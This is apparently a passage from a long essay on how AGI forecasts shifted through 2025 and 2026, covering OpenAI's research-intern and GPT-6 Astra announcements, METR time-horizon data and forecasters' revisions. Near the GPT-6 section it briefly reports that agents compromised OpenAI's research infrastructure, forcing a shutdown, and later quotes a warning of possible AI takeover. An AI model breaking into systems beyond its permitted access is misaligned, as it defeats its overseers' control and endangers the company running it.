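in the 419 days between GPT-5's release and the end of September 2026, or one doubling every 123 days. On the long-run trend of 207 days, the horizon would have grown to only about nine hours. On the faster trend since 2024, with a doubling every 109 days, it would have reached 33 hours. The goal was therefore realistic if the recent pace continued, though GPT-5 had come in somewhat below that pace. (This is a comparison with METR's measurements of software tasks at 50% reliability, and OpenAI did not set the goal that way.)

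Pachocki expected much of the improvement to come from models thinking for longer, where he saw "orders and orders of magnitude to go". Some forecasts had lengthened that year partly because of the argument that thinking time would soon become too expensive. That argument concerned everyday use, while Pachocki was talking about scientific problems important enough for OpenAI to devote an entire data centre to one of them. A company could afford that much computing for a few problems long before it could afford it for every user, so the two views conflict less than they seem to.

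Neither man presented the dates as certain. Altman called them plausible and said that OpenAI had set goals and "missed them miserably before". He later wrote on X, "We may totally fail at this goal". They gave no probabilities, so it is unclear whether March 2028 was OpenAI's median forecast or an optimistic target to organise work around. Ryan Greenblatt had given a 15% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. OpenAI's automated researcher was a less demanding milestone, because people could still do part of the work, but the company was clearly planning for faster progress than he expected.

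When an anonymous viewer asked when AGI would happen, Pachocki said he thought people would one day look back on these years as "the transition period when AGI happened". He said OpenAI now thought of intelligence as one or more curves, on which AI had already passed people in some places. It had once imagined that AGI would arrive at a single moment and solve every problem. Milestones such as winning at chess and Go, using language and solving mathematical problems had turned out to indicate roughly how many years remained, he said, and they were coming closer together. Altman said the term "AGI" had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it was much more useful to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and define that, than to look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone.

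They treated model names similarly. Asked about GPT-6, Pachocki said that OpenAI had tied GPT-3 and GPT-4 closely to the way it trained new models, but that since GPT-5 it no longer linked its releases so tightly to its research. Altman did not know when the company would use the name, but he expected "huge steps forward" within six months. Playing down the name was sensible after the trouble "GPT-5" had caused, but eleven days earlier Altman had used "GPT-6" to mean the next possible leap.

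### From small discoveries to "whooshing by"

On 6 November 2025, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that systems able to beat the smartest people in difficult competitions seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". It did not explain what the percentages measured. The remaining 20% could take longer than the first 80% if it includes skills such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

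OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". On the livestream nine days earlier, Altman had spoken of small discoveries in 2026 and medium or even larger ones by 2028. The written forecast is slightly more cautious for both years. OpenAI is unlikely to have learned much in nine days, so the written forecast was probably just worded more carefully.

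OpenAI began the post with the Turing test, the old idea that a machine counts as intelligent if it can pass for a person in conversation. It wrote that the popular version of this milestone had gone "whooshing by" and daily life had carried on. It expected life to keep feeling "surprisingly constant" even as AI improved rapidly.

Six weeks later, Altman applied the same phrase to AGI in a mid-December interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz for the Big Technology podcast. OpenAI had declared a "Code Red" over Google's new Gemini 3 model (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*). Altman proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. He described the present as a "fuzzy period" in which some people think AGI has arrived, and suggested moving on to superintelligence. He proposed defining it as a system that could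 do a better job as president of the United States, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory than any person, even one with AI to help (Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*).

Altman explained the confusion by saying "we never defined that", but OpenAI had defined AGI in its 2018 charter. The best evidence that models were approaching that definition came from GDPval, OpenAI's test of business tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat human experts on it 74% of the time, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*. The score is impressive, but GDPval, like the occupational test OpenAI cited at the launch, uses set tasks and does not measure autonomy.

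OpenAI also had not yet supplied continual learning, the ability that Altman found missing in August. In a March 2026 podcast appearance, Pachocki still described it as "the thing that we're building", according to the profile of him published with the livestream transcript. He also said that OpenAI was extending reinforcement learning to longer tasks and to work whose results are harder to check. The models improved between August and December, but Altman's answer on AGI changed mainly because he had become willing to accept a looser definition. He was suggesting how people might stop arguing about the word, and he did not announce that OpenAI had built AGI by the standard of its charter.

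### Whether the dates moved later

Before the launch, Altman's forecasts of AGI pointed to the end of the decade at the latest. Windows Central recalls that in 2024 he expected it within five years. In January 2025 he suggested that it might arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029, according to a summary of a TIME article on Longterm Wiki. Set beside what he and Pachocki said afterwards, these forecasts look like this:

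| When | What OpenAI's leaders expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AGI | Within five years |
| January 2025 | AGI | Perhaps by January 2029 |
| September 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | By 2030, or Altman would be "very surprised" |
| October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 |
| October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence | Possibly within a decade |
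| November 2025 | More significant scientific discoveries | 2028 and beyond |
| December 2025 | AGI | Arguably already here |

Almost every row in the table is about a different event, so the table can't prove that OpenAI's expectations stayed the same. But it shows no delay like the two or three years that Kokotajlo added to his forecast. An automated AI researcher in March 2028 would arrive within both of the periods Altman had earlier given for AGI, and most people would consider an AI that can do research on its own close to AGI or past it. If the forecasts are read literally, the only one about AGI itself that changed moved to an earlier date.

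Some short-term hopes were not met. Goldman reports that in late 2024 Altman said AGI might come in 2025, and in January 2025 Altman wrote that agents might join the workforce that year. By the autumn he was talking about AI interns in 2026. His December proposal would make the AGI forecast roughly right, but only by lowering the bar for AGI.

Altman also changed his definition of superintelligence, the term he preferred to AGI. In September he said that a system would start to feel like superintelligence if it made discoveries that human scientists couldn't make unaided. By December it had to run a country, a company or a laboratory better than a person who had AI to help. This is a much harder test, because the person's help improves as AI does. The new definition therefore moved superintelligence further away, though by then Altman was describing AGI as something OpenAI might already have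 built.

### Whether GPT-5 was the reason

Most of this way of talking predates GPT-5's release in August 2025, which suggests that OpenAI didn't invent it to excuse the model. In July 2024 the company showed its staff five levels of progress towards AGI: chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that take actions, AI that aids invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation (Fortune, 2024). None of the levels was called AGI. In January 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that some people would apply it to each of the five levels, as Enlightened Spectator recounts. He hoped the levels would show where things stood more specifically than asking "is it AGI, or is it not AGI", according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

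That same month, Altman also wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Two weeks later, when rumours spread that the company had already built it in secret, he told his followers on X to calm down (Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). In June, two months before the launch, he told a conference held by the data company Snowflake that "mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter", because even the same person will often define it differently (AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025)). Even the idea that AGI would whoosh past with surprisingly little effect on society dates from 2024, according to Windows Central.

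For most of this time, Altman described AGI both as a definite thing that OpenAI knew how to build and as a word too vague to be worth arguing about. After the launch, he used the first description less often and the second more often. GPT-5 may well have caused that shift, since grand claims about AGI had become easier to mock. It probably also contributed to the company's decision to play down the names of its models, since Pachocki used GPT-5 as his example.

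The dated research goals were the main novelty in public, and OpenAI's need to raise money is another plausible explanation for them. On the same livestream, Altman disclosed that OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing infrastructure. He hoped eventually to add a gigawatt of capacity every week at $20 billion per gigawatt, or more than $1 trillion a year. He thought the company would most likely go public, given how much capital it would need. Investors would want to know what the spending was meant to produce and when, even if reviewers had loved GPT-5.

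### A way out or a goal that can be checked

Critics say OpenAI changed the subject once it could not deliver. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, saw another motive. He told Goldman that calling AGI a useless term helped OpenAI avoid regulation while it kept building more powerful models, and that it was smarter for such companies to discuss AGI "in private with their investors". He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that some companies were explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, and that this was dangerous whatever they called it.

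OpenAI's conduct in the following months supports Tegmark only in part. In its November post, OpenAI argued that systems of roughly the current ability should face minimal additional regulation, and it opposed separate rules in each of the 50 states. But it also called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself. OpenAI had also announced a date for automating its own research, which it would hardly have done if it wanted officials to forget about AGI.

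The company also had a contractual reason to care about the definition of AGI, and this too predated GPT-5. Under its agreement with Microsoft, as Goldman described it in August, Microsoft would lose some access to future technology if the board of OpenAI's non-profit declared that the company had achieved AGI. Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause. People inside OpenAI had also debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make such a declaration harder. So much money depended on the definition that almost anything Altman said about it could serve somebody's interest, which makes the clause poor evidence for any particular motive.

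OpenAI says it replaced a vague term with a goal that people can check. The dates are an improvement, because anyone can ask in October 2026 whether OpenAI has its intern, whereas "We know how to build AGI" could never be shown to be wrong. OpenAI was much less clear about what counts as an intern. Pachocki said that it should "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers, but he did not say by how much or who would measure it. The fuller description, about tasks that take a few days, appears in the September 2026 post in which OpenAI declared the goal met. Outsiders could have checked the goal properly only if OpenAI had published a test in advance, such as a set of research tasks and the share the system had to complete without help.

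## Shorter forecasts and the release of GPT-6 in 2026

By April 2026, several forecasters who had lengthened their timelines in late 2025 had shortened them again. In November, the AI Futures Project decided that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027 after all. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, but it seems to have influenced this change as little as GPT-5 influenced the longer timelines of 2025.

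### The coding agents of December 2025

The change began with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. Wiblin recalls that over the following month, tens of thousands of programmers who used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, started saying they could leave it to work alone on a substantial project. Some posted whole games and apps that it had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. Andrej Karpathy, who in October had expected useful agents to take another decade, now wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. He had reversed his view of agents, but he was writing about programming and did not give a new date for AGI.

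Wiblin had just finished explaining why timelines were getting longer, and later said this might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. As far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or any of the other supposed obstacles. The best explanation he had heard was that companies had again used more data and computing power, and that the models had become less likely to go wrong at any one step of a long job. If an agent makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability e, it completes a job of n steps with probability

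P = (1 − e)^n

An agent with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job. Halving the error rate raises that to 138 steps. This calculation leaves out the mistakes that real agents notice and fix. A modest gain in reliability can therefore let people stop supervising an agent, though its score on a benchmark of short questions would barely change. If this is what happened, Karpathy was probably right about the agents he had tried in October. The error was to think that making agents reliable would take ten years and a new kind of model.

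Forecasters who followed the measurements closely were also surprised. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The record then was about five hours, set by Opus 4.5. In February Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered her prediction much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

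### Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, a forecast that can be tested against METR's later results. He started from METR's first estimate for GPT-5, 2.28 hours. That figure is not directly comparable with the 2026 results, because METR used its original method only for models released up to November 2025. On the newer suite, after the March 2026 correction, GPT-5's horizon is 3.38 hours. The table shows the forecast from both starting points, counting from GPT-5's release.

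| Date | Model | Forecast from 2.28 hours | Forecast from 3.38 hours | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 hours | 5.3 hours | about 5 hours |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8 hours | 7.1 hours | about 12 hours |
| 3 July 2026 | Best models then available | 8.8 hours | 13 hours | 12–24 hours |

Greenblatt's forecast is too low every time when measured from the original starting point. With the starting point corrected, it is about right for Opus 4.5, too low for Opus 4.6 and near the bottom of the range for July. The July row makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because the models had come out some time before Wiblin gave that range on 3 July. The pace Greenblatt forecast was probably too slow, but much of the apparent error comes from METR's change of scale.

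The results of 2026 are also too uncertain to settle the matter. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the forecast of 7.1. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge such a model, and had often estimated how long people took on those instead of timing them. In March, METR calculated that capping the length of tasks at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10–15%. By July the best models had reached the top of the scale. A rise from 3.38 hours to between 12 and 24 hours over those 11 months means a doubling every 117 to 180 days, which just includes even Greenblatt's 170.

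An early 2026 analysis of the same data, *METR Time Horizons*, found a much faster trend. It calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Kokotajlo also worried about this in December. The measurements up to July show no clear slowdown, but the best models are now near the limit of what the test can measure, so it would be slow to reveal one.

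### Greenblatt's own revision

Greenblatt had already changed his mind by then, mostly in February. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%, almost exactly reversing the cut he had made in August 2025.

Greenblatt was impressed by how agents handled large software projects that need no new ideas and whose results a computer can check quickly and cheaply. An agent given such a project can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for as long as its budget lasts. A bad decision does little lasting damage because the next round of tests exposes it. Greenblatt tried this on two projects that he thought would take people between three and 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, and the agents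 then did what looked like three to 12 months' worth of that work. The code was poor, and he had to remind the agents to keep going, but one of the programs was close to matching a commercial product in some respects.

He estimated that the time horizon on work of this kind was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about four. On jobs picked at random from inside an AI company, he thought it was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Applied to Opus 4.6, these factors give very different answers:

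| Kind of work | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Random jobs inside an AI company | 4–6 hours |
| METR's tasks | 12 hours |
| Large projects that are easy to check and need no new ideas | 240 hours, or about six working weeks |

People who judged progress by different rows of this table could reasonably disagree. The differences between rows also bear on the earlier dispute about superexponential growth. Greenblatt had thought that horizons were unlikely to grow much faster than exponentially before AI could do month-long tasks reliably. He now believed they were already doing so on easily checked projects, because an agent that can always recover from its mistakes has no obvious limit on how long it can work.

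Greenblatt's probability stayed well below a half because most AI research is not like this. Experiments on large models are expensive to run, and people need judgement to choose them and interpret the results. When he gave his agents a piece of AI research that people had already worked hard to improve, the agents made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their effort on small adjustments and were bad at deciding which ideas to pursue. He thought this kind of judgement, which researchers call taste, was improving considerably more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks.

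Greenblatt's median forecast for a slightly easier milestone, which he called AI R&D parity, was early 2031. A company reaches parity when it would lose less by dismissing everyone who works on AI research than by going back to the AI of 2020. Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030. Both had been surprised by how quickly the models were improving, but neither expected such a milestone as soon as 2027.

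### The AI Futures Project in April and August

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder, an AI able to replace a company's programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's reasons included that METR's new suite showed a faster trend than the old one and that the newest models had stayed on that trend. He therefore shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland settled on 4.5.

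He also lowered the bar. In December he had thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. Opus 4.6 persuaded him that one year would do. The difference is

log2(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings

or a little over six months at four months each. So a good part of the 18-month change came from a judgement about what a given horizon is worth, which no measurement could check. The forecasters also mentioned the revenue of Claude Code, which had passed an annualised $2.5 billion in early February, and the fact that some researchers at AI companies were standing by very early dates.

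A comparison with their own scenario supported the same conclusion. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, the scenario's intelligence explosion would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029, or later if growth in computing power and staff slowed. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

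In August the group changed its method more than its dates. The old method needed a time horizon at which AI could replace programmers, and the forecasters no longer felt sure that any finite number was right. They turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the programmers at AI companies. If u is the uplift, the simple version of the new method assumes that u − 1 doubles every d months, so the wait is

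t = d × log2((u_target − 1) / (u_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. These imply a wait of 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, ending in May 2028, which is very close to his April forecast. Extrapolations of time horizons and of revenue gave him nearly the same date, and he became a little more confident in it.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Kokotajlo supplied the inputs to all three. Nobody knows the present uplift precisely. Staff at Anthropic had reported an average of 4 in April, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part. With his other guesses unchanged, an uplift of 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and one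 of 1.04 pushes it back to the spring of 2030.

### Revenue, messy work and Wiblin's July review

When Wiblin reviewed the evidence again in July 2026, the most striking change was in revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion in May and had been growing at a yearly rate of 8,400%. That rate could not continue, because it would make Anthropic's revenue equal to the whole world's economic output in early 2028. But spending on this scale suggests that customers find the products useful, since they do not usually spend tens of billions of dollars on something that isn't. The price of renting a 2022 Nvidia chip had also risen by half since December, although the cost of a given amount of computing had fallen by about 30% a year over the previous decade.

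Wiblin nevertheless thought the evidence less decisive than it looked. METR's tasks are mostly programming, which takes up a shrinking part of an AI researcher's day as AI does more of it. Agents did much worse at running businesses when researchers put them in charge of simulated vending machines, live events, and a real café and shop, where they had to deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. In his view, one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI was whether AI would become good at such messy work soon after programming or years later. He withdrew much of his earlier argument about the cost of thinking time.

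Jack Clark of Anthropic had come down on the more optimistic side two months before. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, wrote that AI would more likely than not be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and gave this a probability of at least 60%. That is more than twice Greenblatt's figure for much the same event and date. Clark said he had reached the view reluctantly, from public information. In September 2025 he had still been defending Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027, so even at the companies the dates were not all moving in one direction. (The two forecasts describe different capabilities, and he may well have held both.)

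### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Pachocki had set a goal of reaching this by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains more evidence than companies usually publish about their own work.

Most of it shows how much OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents. By mid-August the typical researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on them, at the prices outside developers pay, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. One of the main internal help channels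 was getting fewer questions, and one team had stopped holding advice sessions because so few people came.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the figure of 3.1 measures the work that OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. An hour that an agent spends making no progress counts as much as an hour spent solving a problem. An agent might also do in an hour what would take a person all day, so treating the figure as a count of researchers could overstate or understate the number that agents could replace.

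Success rates are better evidence, and OpenAI found that they generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition of an intern extends to tasks of a few days. Agents presumably need still more help with those, since OpenAI found that they need more steering as tasks get more complex. An AI system classified the outcomes, and the results exclude tasks whose outcome was unclear. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the true success rates are lower.

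Whether OpenAI met its goal depends on which version of the goal one uses. The September definition allows for human direction, so frequent interventions do not mean OpenAI missed it. METR's results make the claim plausible, because the best models already had horizons of 12 to 24 hours in July. But Pachocki had said in October 2025 that the intern should meaningfully speed up OpenAI's researchers, and there is less evidence of that. OpenAI wrote that its findings were "consistent with the broader impression many of us have internally", but did not estimate how much faster research was going. It warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the rise in code and experiments, because the tasks that AI does worst will take up a growing share of people's time. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did.

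OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards its next goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would need to do the planning and make the judgements that OpenAI's researchers were still handling themselves.

### GPT-6 Astra and the launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three days before the announcement about the intern. It came 13 months after GPT-5, so Altman kept his promise of a shorter wait. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, greeted the release with "Welcome to the AGI era". At GPT-5's launch, Altman had told reporters that that model was not AGI.

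Brockman's phrase sounds like the announcement OpenAI never made about GPT-5, but it commits the company to very little, because it refers to a period and not to what the model can do. Pachocki had likewise talked in 2025 of a "transition period" in which AGI happened. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter requires highly autonomous systems, and by that definition the research report of 6 September is evidence against taking the phrase literally. OpenAI's researchers still had to step in during most of the successful half-day tasks, and the automated AI researcher was still a goal for 2028.

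Astra seems to have been a larger technical step than GPT-5. A good measure of this is how well a model does when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports such a test. The researchers estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that Astra had an even chance of solving. This time horizon was most likely 15 to 40 minutes, but could have been anywhere from eight minutes to an hour, because Astra solved too much of the test for a precise measurement. They had used models released up to April 2026 to forecast that the horizon might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so Astra was years ahead of the forecast. It did especially well on problems that need several consecutive steps of reasoning, including the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which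 had been one of GPT-5's weak points.

Longer reasoning in writing produced much of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it cannot explain this result, because the test forbids written reasoning. A bigger or better pretrained model could explain the gain. Epoch AI had expected in 2025 that GPT-6 would need a larger training run than GPT-4.5, and Greenblatt had expected companies to scale up training substantially in 2026, mostly through pretraining. Astra's scores are consistent with both expectations but don't confirm them, because better training methods could also have taught the model to reason more without writing out the steps.

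Critics complained in August 2025 that GPT-5 had advanced too little, whereas before Astra's release OpenAI was having trouble keeping its models under control. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra's ability to break into computer systems might reach "critical", the highest risk level in its safety rules, and it then restricted work on Astra to more secure environments. Over the following week, Astra-class models used 59% less computing power for reinforcement learning, but researchers shifted about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's overall research.

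On the same weekend that OpenAI described its faster research, Pachocki published an essay about its dangers. Both pieces were about recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. Willison (2026) remarked that recursive self-improvement seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI". The comparison fits because the company had again found a new term for its goal, though faster research is easier to measure than AGI.

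Astra also had little visible effect on forecasts. When a reader asked whether the coming model had influenced the AI Futures Project's August forecast, one of the forecasters said it hadn't, because their calculations already assumed that companies would release a more powerful model every few months. Altman's hope of a leap in science came closest to being fulfilled in mathematics, but some of the most impressive progress came before GPT-6, just as o1 had come before GPT-5. Wiblin's July review already included an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

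### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The largest change in forecasts followed a report on Anthropic, which METR published on 5 November 2026 after an 11-week investigation at the company. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. It found that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score of the company's best models had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

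The estimate depends on how one judges the difficulty of the tests. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR got figures between 1.1 and 2.9 under other assumptions. METR did not think that faster growth in training compute could explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the evidence. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, and stressed how uncertain this was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlighted that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further.

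Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what this meant for their forecasts. They concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's figures lead there directly:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This is a much larger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on computing power for experiments. If progress grew with the square root of researchers' productivity, for example, they would have to become almost three times (1.7²) as productive. In *AI 2027*, progress reaches this speed five months later. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

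All the forecasters now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters define AGI as an AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and they put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. Marcus had written in September 2025 that the chances of AGI by 2027 seemed remote.

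The group tried several ways of dating the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full forecasting model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help with research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's work that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
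| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on information from one company, so they could all be wrong together. The earliest date is the least trustworthy because the forecasters got it by discarding every run of their model that did not match METR's estimate, and the model had given such a speed-up a very low probability. The few remaining runs may be right about the speed-up for the wrong reasons. The forecasters said they had hurried to publish and might have made mistakes, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. They were still unsure why their model had failed.

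Epoch AI's public index is another reason for caution, because up to June 2026 the best models on it were still close to the trend line that GPT-5 had matched. This need not contradict METR. Anthropic might have sped up partly by catching up with its rivals, and its unreleased models may be further ahead than the ones Epoch AI can test. But public results up to June did not show the pace of progress doubling, and METR's strongest evidence is not public.

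### Disagreement at the end of 2026

METR's report persuaded other people too. In late 2025, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interviews had done much to spread the view that AI could not do significant jobs without continual learning or some other major advance. On 13 November 2026, Patel said he had changed his mind. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned that AI might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause.

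Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that these people were moving in the right direction but that some were going too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. He asked why it had taken a report from METR to convince people of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own work for months. He thought much of the revision was people correcting their earlier failure to react. There is some truth to this. Greenblatt, Cotra and the AI Futures Project had all been surprised in the spring by how fast coding agents were improving, but in August Kokotajlo and Lifland had still barely changed their dates.

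Others still expected a much longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median is more than a decade later than the AI Futures Project's, but about the next two years they disagree only on whether such an outcome is a serious risk or the most likely one.
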